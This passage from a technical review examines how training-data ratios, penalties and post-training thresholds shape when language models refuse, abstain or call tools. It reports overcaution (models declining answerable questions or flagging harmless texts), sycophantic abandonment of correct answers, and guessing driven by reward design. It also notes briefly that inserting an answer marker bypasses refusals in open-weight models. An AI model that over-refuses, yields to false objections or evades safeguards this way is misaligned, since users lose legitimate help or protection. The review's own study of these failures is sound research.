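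### Changing the share of "I don't know"

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) kept the training set at 20,000 examples and varied how many had a real answer and how many had "I don't know". As the share of real answers rose, the model gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, which is what a lower threshold for answering would produce. The effect was large on two sets of easier questions and smaller on two harder sets. Longer training can't explain it because the total was fixed, but this also meant that every added answer removed an "I don't know".

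The choice of examples also mattered. An, Lou and colleagues used the model's internal state to estimate how clearly each question was known or unknown to it, and trained on only a quarter of the data. Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 out of 100 on a combined measure of answering and abstaining when trained on the clearest quarter, and 73.2 when trained on the least clear quarter.

This seems to contradict the results on refusal, where harmless prompts that look harmful were especially useful. The difference may be due to how reliable the labels are. A person can check that a question about photography is harmless, but a question at the edge of a model's knowledge may be labeled as known only because the model guessed correctly.

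*FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a model that answers banking questions from retrieved documents. To find the best share of questions that the documents could not answer, the paper tested values from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points. It reports 22% as the best compromise between unsupported answers and needless abstentions. Above 26%, the model failed to answer many questions for which it had enough evidence.

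Training a model to abstain can also make it decline too many answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports that such training raised one 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions, while every model outside its family attempted at least 73%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between attempts and abstentions rather than beyond it. However, the paper's trade-off curve joins the best results of different models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger commercial model, so a small model could improve on its own earlier curve and still not rise above that one.

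### Setting a price for wrong answers

Developers can also tell a model explicitly how confident it must be to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can never lower the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer.

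If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering is the better choice when this quantity is positive. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the model should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this target, but that would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

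The least-cost rule applies here too. Abstaining when the answer would have been right forfeits 1 point, and answering wrongly loses 3, so the model should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. To get the same threshold from the training mix, a developer would also need to know how many questions the model can't answer. If it can't answer 40% of them, the odds of meeting such a question in deployment are 2 to 3. Multiplying by 3 gives training odds of 2 to 1, or two "I don't know" examples for every answer.

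Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and learns from a score, can use such penalties directly. Kang and colleagues gave one model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong answer or an abstention. That model guessed on unfamiliar questions. A second model lost nothing for abstaining, so answering raised its expected score only when it was more than 60% confident. It abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The difference came from the rewards rather than the mix of questions.

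*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty still commits the developer to one threshold, and so to one operating point. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) covers another problem, the risk of collapse. Once a model abstains in every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward, so comparing them teaches it nothing.

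### Do models follow a stated target?

A stated confidence target has little effect on how often small open models abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its scoring rule awards *t* points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target *t*. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same increase made the models abstain slightly less.

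The models' poor knowledge of their own abilities can't fully explain why they barely respond to the target. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the target, and they still barely responded. Training one 7-billion-parameter model on examples with two different targets did not teach it to follow other targets consistently. Larger models do somewhat better. In a later test by Kalai's group, which Moon summarizes, four leading models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

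Offering the option to abstain has a large effect on current models too. *FinCutBench* (2026) asked them 1,800 multiple-choice financial questions about January to September 2026. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer, it was right 53.8% of the time. With "I don't know" as an option, it abstained in 96.4% of its responses and was right in 98.4% of the rest. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring, abstaining this often scores higher than answering everything if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.1 points (a target of 52%). GPT-5.6 Terra abstained in 63.7% of responses and was right in only 52.2% of the rest.

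### Training a model to stand its ground

Language models often abandon correct answers when a user objects, which is a form of sycophancy. One obvious remedy is to train on conversations in which the model holds firm. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tested whether this makes a model reject valid objections too.

They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored well if it contained the right answer or led to right answers later in the debate. They used pairs of better and worse replies as preference data. One version of the training used only cases where the model should resist, another used only cases where it should give way, and a third used equal numbers of both. Cases of giving way were scarcer, so they limited the other versions to the same amount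 of data.

The table shows how often each model ended with the right answer. The first figure is for debates where the model started right and was given a wrong objection, and the second is for debates where it started wrong and was given a true correction.

| Model | Before training | Accept only | Resist only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% / 66% | 21% / 63% | 65% / 22% | 53% / 59% |
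| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% / 59% | 28% / 57% | 55% / 19% | 62% / 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% / 62% | 42% / 66% | 51% / 14% | 80% / 69% |

If a model were equally likely to keep its answer whether or not it was right, the two figures would add up to at most 100. Resist-only training changed Mistral's total from 91 to 87, so it mostly moved the threshold for changing an answer. Balanced training raised the total to 112, and to 149 for the largest model, so it made the models better at keeping right answers and changing wrong ones. The trained 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer mainly when it assigned a high probability to the other answer and a low one to its own.

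Testing only whether the model resisted pushback would have hidden much of the damage from resist-only training. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the original 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%. The resist-only version lost less than one point, but it started at only 44%, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. The balanced version stayed at 73%.

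These results strongly support including contrast examples, but they don't show that equal numbers are best, because the experiment tested only 0%, 50% and 100%. The right share should depend on how often users are right when they object. If they are right four times out of five, then under the classifier formula, balanced data is appropriate only if giving in to a false correction is four times as bad as rejecting a true one. Nobody has tested whether the formula applies to this kind of training, and the results on preference data give reason to doubt that it does.

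*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) also used equal numbers. For each trivia question, the researchers wrote one prompt in which the user believes a wrong answer and one in which the user believes the right one, to keep the model from always disagreeing. The precaution is sensible, but they did not compare equal numbers with other proportions.

Newer tests confirm the danger of one-sided training. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a simulated user hesitantly offered the right answer to 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong. Models trained only to be skeptical could reject these corrections. Models trained with the paper's method, which was also meant to teach them to resist false claims, accepted 65% to 80% of them, depending on the model.

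Including both goals in training does not always work, though. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that reducing one error often increased the other, even when training targeted both. The two behaviors relied on overlapping parts of the network, and the amount of overlap varied by model and task. When reducing one error increases the other, changing the ratio would only trade one for the other. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the balance between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones also depends on how much the model may write before it answers. A model trained on the same mix could therefore look too stubborn or too compliant, depending on how much a test lets it write first.

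### When no tool fits

Many models can call tools, such as a weather service or a customer database, by writing a command that another program runs. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on examples of correct calls made small models better at choosing a tool but worse at making no call when no tool was suitable. To correct this, they took existing examples, removed the right tool from the list of options and changed the target response to an empty list, so that each new example formed a contrast pair with its original.

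They then varied the share of these examples while keeping the training set at 10,000. As the share rose, Qwen2-1.5B became better at declining to call a tool and worse at calling the right one. The overall score was highest at a share of about 10%, so they added 7,500 such examples to a dataset of 60,000. They caution that the best share may differ for other models and datasets. Like the experiment with 20,000 trivia questions, this one is fairly direct evidence that the proportion matters.

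Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, divided holding back into two behaviors: asking for missing information and admitting that the available tools can't help. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best with two examples of calling tools for every example of either kind of holding back. They also tried preference training. The table shows accuracy on a separate test.

| Model and training | Right call when a tool fits | No call when none fits |
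|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, existing tool data | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| With new examples | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| With preference training instead | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8 billion parameters, existing tool data | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| With new examples | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| With preference training instead | 62.5% | 78.1% |

For the smaller model, the new examples prevented 26.4 unsuitable calls per 100 requests that had no suitable tool, but lost 6.2 correct calls per 100 requests that had one. If one request in ten has no suitable tool, the new examples are an improvement only if making an unsuitable call is more than about twice as bad as losing a correct one.

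Preference training did better on both measures, and in the larger model it greatly reduced unsuitable calls without reducing correct ones. This suggests that the model distinguished more sharply between cases that need a tool and cases that don't. However, the improvement can't be attributed to the ratio, because Ross and colleagues changed the training method and raised the share of cases that need a tool at the same time.

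Another kind of negative example, which is easier to produce, pairs tools with unrelated requests at random. Training on these examples made the model decline more often in general, including when it should have called a tool. Like plain harmless prompts in refusal training, unrelated requests are so easy to recognize that they teach the model little about subtle mismatches, such as a request for a student's grades when the only tool searches student records.

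### Why the best shares differ

The best share of examples that teach holding back was 22% for the banking model, about 10% for Hammer and 33% for When2Call. If 5% of requests in use call for holding back, the formula gives implied cost ratios of 5.4, 2.1 and 9.5. Each team chose the share that did best on its own tests, so these ratios shouldn't be read as the teams' opinions about harm. Lin and colleagues, for example, used the overall score of a public benchmark, which is a weighted average of several categories. Giving more weight to requests that no tool fits would have favored a larger share.

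## Is it better to set the threshold after training?

Setting the threshold after training is usually better if the model produces a score that the developer can read and correct. The developer trains the model to estimate how likely a request is to be harmful, then sets the threshold for the model in use according to how serious it is to refuse a harmless request compared with answering a harmful one. In most available comparisons, this worked at least as well as weighting the two errors during training. But many chat models produce no such score, and a threshold cannot replace missing contrast examples.

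The main advantage of setting the threshold after training is that one model can serve several policies. Suppose a homework service for children considers a miss 200 times as bad as a false refusal, while a computer security company considers it 5 times as bad. By the least-cost rule, the homework service should refuse requests with more than a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and the security company those with more than a 17% chance. Both can use the same model with different thresholds. The alternative is to train a model for each policy. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier, Aegis-Guard, that has separately fine-tuned "Defensive" and "Permissive" versions. A customer who wanted something in between would have to fine-tune another version or set a threshold.

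A threshold can also vary from case to case. A developer can set a lower threshold for requests about weapons than for insults, just as Elkan's bank should block large payments at a lower probability of fraud than small ones. If harmful requests turn out to be ten times rarer than expected, the developer can correct the model's log-odds instead of rebuilding the training data.

### Choosing and learning

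*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can serve its users worse when its training loss is weighted by how much each kind of error harms them, although developers often assume the opposite. The training loss determines both how the model turns the information it has into an output, which the paper calls choosing, and how much the loss falls when the model has more information, which the paper calls learning. Weighting errors by harm gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning.

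Their main example is a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the model's best estimate of the probability of pneumonia is *p*, it minimizes the weighted loss by reporting

$$\frac{99p}{99p + (1-p)}$$

A patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia now gets a score of 50%, so a 50% cutoff has the effect of a 1% threshold, as the costs require. But suppose the model learns to divide a group of patients with a 50% chance of pneumonia into some with a 20% chance and others with 80%. Their scores change from 99% to 96% and 99.7%, so learning this large difference in risk hardly changes the model's output or its loss.

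Calculus gives the size of this effect for two classes whose weights average 1. Learning a small distinction between patients whose probability is near *p* reduces the weighted loss 1.98/(1 + 98*p*) times as much as it reduces the ordinary loss.

| True probability of pneumonia | Score after weighted training | Reward for a small distinction, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1.8 |
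| 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.04 |

The table also shows that weighted training rewards small distinctions near 1% just as much as ordinary training does, and rewards them more below 1%. This weakens the argument, because a doctor with these costs needs to know which patients are above 1% and which are below. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities. The theory therefore shows only that weighting can hurt.

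Their experiments compared weighted training with ordinary training followed by the formula above. They used neural networks for chest X-rays and transformers for CIFAR photographs, with five runs of each method. In all but one test, a single class had 99 times the weight of each of the others. The remaining test weighted each class by its rarity. The table gives the average loss and the average credit for correct final decisions, both calculated with the same weights.

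| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Decisions, weighted training | Decisions, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
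| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting after training gave a lower average loss in every test, even though the weighted models had trained on that loss. For pneumonia it was better in every run and after every pass through the data, so when training stopped can't explain the result. The two methods differed much less in their final decisions, where they tied for two of the X-ray classes and nearly tied for cats. In these experiments, a developer who only needs a yes or no would lose little by waiting until after training to adjust, and would sometimes do slightly better.

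Models trained without weights need the threshold adjustment. Without it, they did significantly worse on the weighted measures than models trained with weights, and their results were the worst of the three approaches.

The incentive to learn may not be the whole explanation. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, but with a weight of 99 they had about 23% of the total weight, so the weighted models depended heavily on a small number of images. Autor and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. They doubt it because unweighted models did worse without the adjustment. But unadjusted probabilities would score badly on a 99-to-1 loss even if the explanation were right, so this comparison doesn't rule it out.

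All of these tasks were image classification. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) is a broader but weaker test, with 45 tasks, 30 of them artificial and 10 from a single set of handwritten digits. The table shows how much two methods improved the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, over ordinary training with a threshold of 0.5. One method only tuned the threshold, and the other also used SMOTE to add artificial positive examples to the training data.

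| Learner | Threshold only | Artificial positives and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Small neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

Three of the four learners did better with threshold tuning alone. Adding class weights didn't help those three either. Their average gain was 0.055 with weights and a tuned threshold, and 0.067 with the threshold alone. The fourth, a small neural network, was a large exception. It may have learned too little about the rare class from the original data for any threshold to make up the difference. Chat models are also neural networks, but they have already learned a great deal before fine-tuning.

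### How a refusal marker works

To set a threshold for a chat model, a developer first needs a score. Jain and colleagues got theirs from two markers, one for refusing and one for answering. They put the matching marker at the start of every training response, and the model learned to produce a marker first and then refuse or answer accordingly.

For each new request, the model computes the probability of the refusal marker before it writes anything. If the probability exceeds the threshold, the system inserts the refusal marker and the model writes a refusal. Otherwise the model begins with the answer marker. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model replies that H.G. Wells wrote it when the threshold is low, but answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952 when the threshold is high.

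Finding a good threshold takes little computation, because the developer needs only the marker's probability for each test request, not a full response. In one experiment, the researchers gave each of five categories of refusal its own marker, including one for unsafe requests and one for incomplete questions. A developer can then apply a threshold to selected categories. If the most probable refusal marker belongs to a selected category and its probability exceeds the threshold, the model refuses. Otherwise, the model uses whichever marker is most probable.

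The researchers used this to make the model refuse more often in two categories where it had often failed to: requests that treat it as a person, and questions with no definite answer. They compared the result with that of lowering the threshold on a model that had only one refusal marker.

| Setting | Refused when it should (average of five categories) | Answerable lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
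| Category markers, default | 88.8% | 11.6% |
| Category markers, threshold of 0.1 for two categories | 92.3% | 11.9% |
| Single marker, default | 90.8% | 13.3% |
| Single marker, threshold of 0.1 | 94.4% | 22.8% |

The paper describes the single threshold as doubling refusals of lookalikes, from 11.6% to 22.8%, but these figures come from two different models. With the single threshold, the single-marker model refused about 86 of the 379 lookalikes, up from about 50 at its own default. The category thresholds added only about one such refusal. Both changes raised correct refusals by about 3.5 percentage points, so separate thresholds achieved the same benefit with almost no additional false refusals.

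The categories overlapped somewhat. Switching off one category's marker usually had little effect on other kinds of refusal. But the model declined many requests that treated it as a person even with the marker for those requests switched off. A request for stock tips, for example, could also count as unsafe or as needing current information, so the model used another category's marker.

The markers also control only part of a model's behavior. The single-marker model refused in 46 of the 323 responses that began with the answer marker. On XSTest, it normally refused 90.5% of unsafe prompts, and it still refused 63.5% when the researchers turned the refusal marker off completely. Moving the threshold therefore can't take the model all the way from refusing everything to refusing nothing. The remaining refusals depend on what the model learned in training, including the effect of the training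 ratio.

### Chat models without a marker

Most chat models have no refusal marker, and refusals can begin in many ways. One workaround is to use the probability of a typical opening. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) did this for a small Llama model with the phrase "I can't", which began about 88% of its refusals. The phrase's probability predicted refusals with an area under the trade-off curve of only 0.764, where 0.5 is chance.

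*Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds up the probabilities of a list of phrases, such as "I cannot" and "It is not ethical". *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out that methods like this require a handwritten list. They also depend on refusals having predictable openings. Kim and Kim reduced false refusals by removing the standard apology, and a model trained their way would be harder to control with such a list.

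Another option is to leave the chat model unchanged and score requests with a separate checker. *RISA* (2026) uses two thresholds on the checker's score, one for allowing a request and one for refusing it. If the chat model refuses a request whose score passes the threshold for allowing, the system generates a new response. If the chat model answers a request whose score passes the threshold for refusing, the system enforces a refusal. When the score falls between the thresholds, the original response stands, so the chat model's training ratio still matters for doubtful cases.

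Publishing a model's weights lets anyone who runs the model change its threshold. Jain and colleagues note that a user might insert the answer marker to avoid a refusal, and that a company serving the model over the internet can filter such markers out. The company can't do this when the model runs on a user's own computer. A cautious training ratio is harder to undo, because that takes more training rather than a changed setting. It still isn't permanent, since even fine-tuning on mathematics or translation can make a model less safe.

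### How accurate are the probabilities of safety classifiers?

Safety classifiers do provide scores, but a threshold based on costs works as intended only if a score of 10% means a 10% chance of harm. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct:

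$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of predictions in group *m*, and *N* is the total. If a classifier is always 95% confident and right 80% of the time, the error is 15%.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine classifiers and found them generally overconfident. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 existing classifiers, and *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four classifiers with general-purpose chat models. The table shows average errors for the three classifiers that both newer studies tested.

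| Classifier | Liu, Huang and colleagues, prompts | Liu, Huang and colleagues, responses | Lek and colleagues | Hu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | | | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The same classifier can look well or badly calibrated depending on the test. For Llama Guard 3, the average error ranges from 9.5% to 24%. Good ranking doesn't ensure good calibration. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best of the existing classifiers at ranking unsafe content above safe content, but its calibration error averaged 13.8% and ranged from 3% to 27% across test sets. Some of this error may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful, because Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode on every test set, including those whose labelers were more permissive.

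Lek and colleagues also built a classifier, LLaDA-Guard, whose score is unusually well suited to adjusting the threshold after training. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then takes the ratio. This is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, so a developer can in principle combine it with any base rate and any weighting of false alarms against misses. Its average calibration error was 8.8%, the lowest in their test. They still used a cutoff of 0.5 in their comparisons, partly because the base rate needed to choose a better one is often unknown.

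*Temperature scaling* is a common remedy for overconfidence. It divides the log-odds of every score by one number, the temperature, which the developer fits on labeled examples. Hu tried it on six general-purpose chat models deciding whether to flag a text. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

This correction can change decisions at any threshold other than 50%, although Hu emphasizes that it changes none. It matters more as the threshold moves further from 50%. With Gemma-2-9B's temperature of 6.2, a raw score of 0.1% becomes 25%. A developer whose weighing of false alarms against misses implies a 10% threshold would allow that text using the raw score and flag it using the corrected one.

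Temperature scaling can't correct a model that flags too many texts overall, because it only moves scores toward 50%. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts in Hu's test, and its calibration error was still 11.8% after scaling, compared with 3.5% to 5.1% for the other models. The test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, so the developer still has to correct for the base rate, as after balanced training.

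Any correction applies only to the set-up in which the developer fitted it. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Some commercial models don't allow correction. Hu could not measure the calibration of GPT-5.4-mini's token probabilities because its interface does not provide them.

### Distinctions the model has not learned

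Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) explains that calibration concerns averages, so a calibrated model can give the same score to cases with very different probabilities. In the earlier example, 90 of the 200 real requests containing "shoot" were harmful. A model that detects only the word could give all 200 a calibrated score of 45%, and no threshold could then separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

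More training can teach a model a distinction it lacks. Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had trained to reason before answering. Its false-alarm rate was 16.5%, compared with 85% for the original model, though its miss rate was higher, at 21% compared with 8%. The bell-curve measure, *d*′, was about 1.8 for the reasoning model and 0.4 for the original, so no threshold on the original model's scores could be expected to produce that improvement.

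Sending uncertain cases to people has the same limitation. When Hu removed the half of the texts that each model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Many of OLMo's mistakes had high confidence scores, and temperature scaling would not help because it doesn't change how the texts rank by confidence.

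A developer who sets the threshold later can therefore choose the training ratio that best helps the model tell harmful requests from lookalikes, adding contrast examples as long as they improve that ability. Because lookalikes shift the scores of some requests more than others, a single correction to the log-odds won't fully undo their effect, so the developer should check the threshold on a random sample of real requests. That can take a lot of labeling, because if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains only about 10 harmful ones. In Musayev's tests, the average gain from tuning a threshold was 0.120 when there were 15 to 40 negatives for every positive, but 0.045 when there were more than 100, perhaps because so few positives were left to tune it on.

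## Should developers derive the ratio from stated judgments of harm?

Developers should state how bad they consider a miss relative to a false refusal, but putting that number into a formula rarely produces a reliable training ratio. The number is more useful for choosing among trained models or setting a threshold after training. It also gives outsiders a specific claim to dispute. Some objections to stating this judgment are reasons to give ranges or separate figures instead of a single number, and others can be only partly answered.

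### Three ways to use a stated cost

The most direct proposal is to compute the ratio by reversing the formula for the implied cost ratio, so that the cost ratio times the deployment odds gives the training odds. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false refusal and 1 request in 100 is harmful, the deployment odds are 1 to 99 and the training odds should be 20 to 99, which makes about 17% of the training examples harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, about half of the examples should be harmful.

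| One miss is as bad as | 1 in 100 harmful in use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false refusals | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 200 false refusals | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 10,000 false refusals | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Some of these mixes would be hard to use. A set with 99% refusals is close to the refusal-only training that made five Arabic-capable models refuse almost everything. A 20,000-example set with 0.2% refusals would contain only 40 of them, which may be too few to teach the behavior.

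Refusal training also rarely meets the formula's assumptions, and the mix is only one of several factors that affect how often a model refuses. A computed share of 17% is therefore a reasonable starting point for a search, but the developer still has to measure the result.

A second proposal is to publish a target operating point and search for a mix that reaches it. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* recommends a version of this. The developer measures how often the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts, sets a target, and decides how serious each kind of error is. The developer then tries different mixes and other methods, and repeats the best run with new random seeds, other judges and every relevant script or dialect. As an illustration, the researchers took the versions that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts and chose the one with the fewest false refusals.

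Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B show how such a rule can conflict with a weighing of harms. After fine-tuning on 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals, the model refused 18.6% of harmless prompts and 92.4% of harmful ones. Further preference training lowered these rates to 13.7% and 89.5%. The 90% rule selects the first version because the second falls half a point short on harmful prompts, even though the second refuses fewer harmless ones.

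Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. The stricter version refuses 2.9 more harmful requests than the looser one, but also 485 more harmless ones. It is better only if answering one harmful request is worse than refusing about 167 harmless ones. If only 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, that threshold rises to about 1,690.

This calculation counts every non-refusal as a miss, although reviewers judged only 25 of 44 such responses harmful. If the same share of the additional responses here is harmful, then at a base rate of 1%, a harmful answer would have to be about 290 times as bad as a false refusal to justify the stricter version.

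Anyone with suitable test prompts can check whether a model meets a published target. But catching the last few harmful prompts needed to meet it can add many more false refusals in some models than in others.

A target also lets the developer use methods other than the ratio. Adding Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, to the original Fanar model cut false refusals from 28.8% to 5.4% and raised refusals of harmful prompts from 74.7% to 82.2%, even though the classifier doesn't officially support Arabic. The training mix the researchers selected for Fanar gave 14.0% false refusals and 90.0% refusals of harmful prompts. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, that mix is better than the classifier only if answering a harmful prompt is more than about 109 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

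The third proposal is to publish the costs and apply them after training. With a cost ratio of 20, the system refuses requests that have more than a 4.8% chance of being harmful. With a cost ratio of 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%.

This works only if the model's score is accurate enough at the threshold where the decision changes. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a score used with one fixed threshold needs to be calibrated only at that threshold, as long as other cases fall on the correct side of it. When the base rate is uncertain, the score needs to be calibrated over a range.

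Suppose a developer with a cost ratio of 20 uses a classifier trained on balanced data, and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 requests are harmful. The correct cutoff on the classifier's raw score is then between 83% and 98%. The developer should concentrate on labeling requests with scores in that range, since an error that moved a score from 10% to 30% would not change any decision.

If a model produces a usable score, developers usually do best to apply the judgments of harm after training. For other models, they still have to search for an operating point.

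### Why the judgment is unavoidable

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar problem called *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide how much is enough based on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

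Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Developers divide the work the same way when they train a classifier to estimate probabilities and let customers set the threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability must already accept that the probability has that value, which again requires deciding when the evidence is good enough. Likewise, a developer has to decide when a classifier's probabilities are accurate enough to release.

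In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Experts examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumors. Calling an ambiguous slide cancerous risks unnecessary regulation, while calling it benign risks harm to public health.

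People who label training data for refusals face the same choice with ambiguous requests. If they label every ambiguous request harmful, a model can be perfectly calibrated to those labels and still refuse too much for someone with a narrower definition of harm. Publishing the relative harms used to set a threshold doesn't reveal how ambiguous requests were labeled, so developers should also publish their rules for labeling them.

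These arguments show that developers can't avoid weighing one kind of error against another, but not that they must express the result as a number. A scientist can demand strong evidence without specifying how much worse one error is than the other. Medicine offers a practical reason for using numbers.

### How do decision curves compare models?

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced *decision curve analysis* in 2006 to show whether using a medical prediction model would do more good than harm. The method calculates a model's *net benefit*:

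$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the risk above which a doctor would treat. The last fraction is 1 divided by the cost ratio, so it converts false positives into the same unit as true positives.

Researchers plot net benefit over a range of thresholds and compare the model with treating everyone and treating no one. Doctors and patients who disagree about the exact threshold can still agree on a model if it has the highest net benefit at every threshold they consider reasonable. Flores and colleagues note that decision curve analysis has avoided summarizing each curve by the area under it, so when the curves cross, it gives no overall winner.

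The same calculation works for chat models. The table applies it to three versions of Qwen2.5-7B and to a policy of refusing everything, for 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Each harmful request refused adds 1 to the score, and false refusals subtract the appropriate amount. Answering everything always scores 0. The original model refused 8.3% of harmless prompts and 69.9% of harmful ones.

| One miss is as bad as | Refuse everything | Original model | Looser version (13.7% / 89.5%) | Stricter version (18.6% / 92.4%) |
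|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false refusals | −395 | 28.8 | 21.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 61.7 | 75.9 | 74.0 |
| 300 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| 1,000 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| 2,000 | 95.1 | 69.5 | 88.8 | 91.5 |

At a cost ratio of 20, the original model is better than either version with further training, and the stricter version is barely better than answering everything. Above about 1,060, refusing everything is better than using the stricter version. Stating the ratio lets developers notice when their judgments conflict. Few would accept a chatbot that refuses every request, so a developer who states a cost ratio of 2,000 for this model probably expects fewer than 1 request in 100 to be harmful, or doesn't really consider an average miss that bad.

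### Whose costs should count?

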